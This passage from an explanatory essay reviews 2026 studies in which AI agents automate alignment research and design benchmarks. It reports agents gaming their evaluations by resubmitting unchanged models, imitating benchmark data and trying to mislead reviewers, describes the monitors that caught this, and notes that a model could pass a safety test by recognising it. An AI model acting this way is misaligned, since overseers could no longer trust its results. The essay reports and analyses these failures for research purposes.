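Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), also dealt with problems that researchers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. They cited Bowkis and colleagues in explaining why this kind of research was comparatively safe to automate.

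There was no weak teacher. Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to train open models of two to seven billion parameters, and could not copy answers from a stronger model. They tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. The measure resembles PGR, but it runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect one:

share of gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

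The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, so these methods transferred better than the April methods did on Sonnet 4.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. This compares an average human proposal with the result of a long search by the agents. The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one, and the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates it.

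The researchers checked that training did not make models much less capable, but the check was loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed the check. Chen and colleagues gave the paper version a more cautious title, which drops "reliably" and refers to "well-characterized" failures, and they write that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

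Cheating was less common than the April experience might have suggested. One monitor read the code before each run, and another searched the agents' records afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and none of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

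In one part of the study, a weaker model again supervised a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. Because the weaker model acted as a researcher rather than just supplying labels, its mistakes mattered less as long as the tests caught them. But the results came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on, and they cover only the ten failures in the study.

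### Who designs the tests?

Both Anthropic studies depend on people to build good tests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations was replacing coming up with ideas and trying them as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If agents could also design evaluations, that bottleneck might not last.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October. The researchers, most of them at Meta, asked an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, saw how other models performed on them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. AI judges checked that the tasks were valid, since an agent could otherwise make a benchmark hard by making it impossible.

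Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to be informative about a strong model. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. The judges found that some tasks in these experiments gave away their answers and that others used well-known programming errors. A one-sentence instruction from a person helped a little. With detailed instructions and selected source material, the agent made a benchmark about scientific peer review on which Opus 5 scored 66. Detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84 on another benchmark, which was about avoiding research ideas that had already failed.

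These experiments are small, with a single run without human help, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. They also concern tests of research skill, where a low score is a useful sign that a test is hard. A test of honesty or safety would be harder to judge, because a model could pass it by being safe or by recognising the test.
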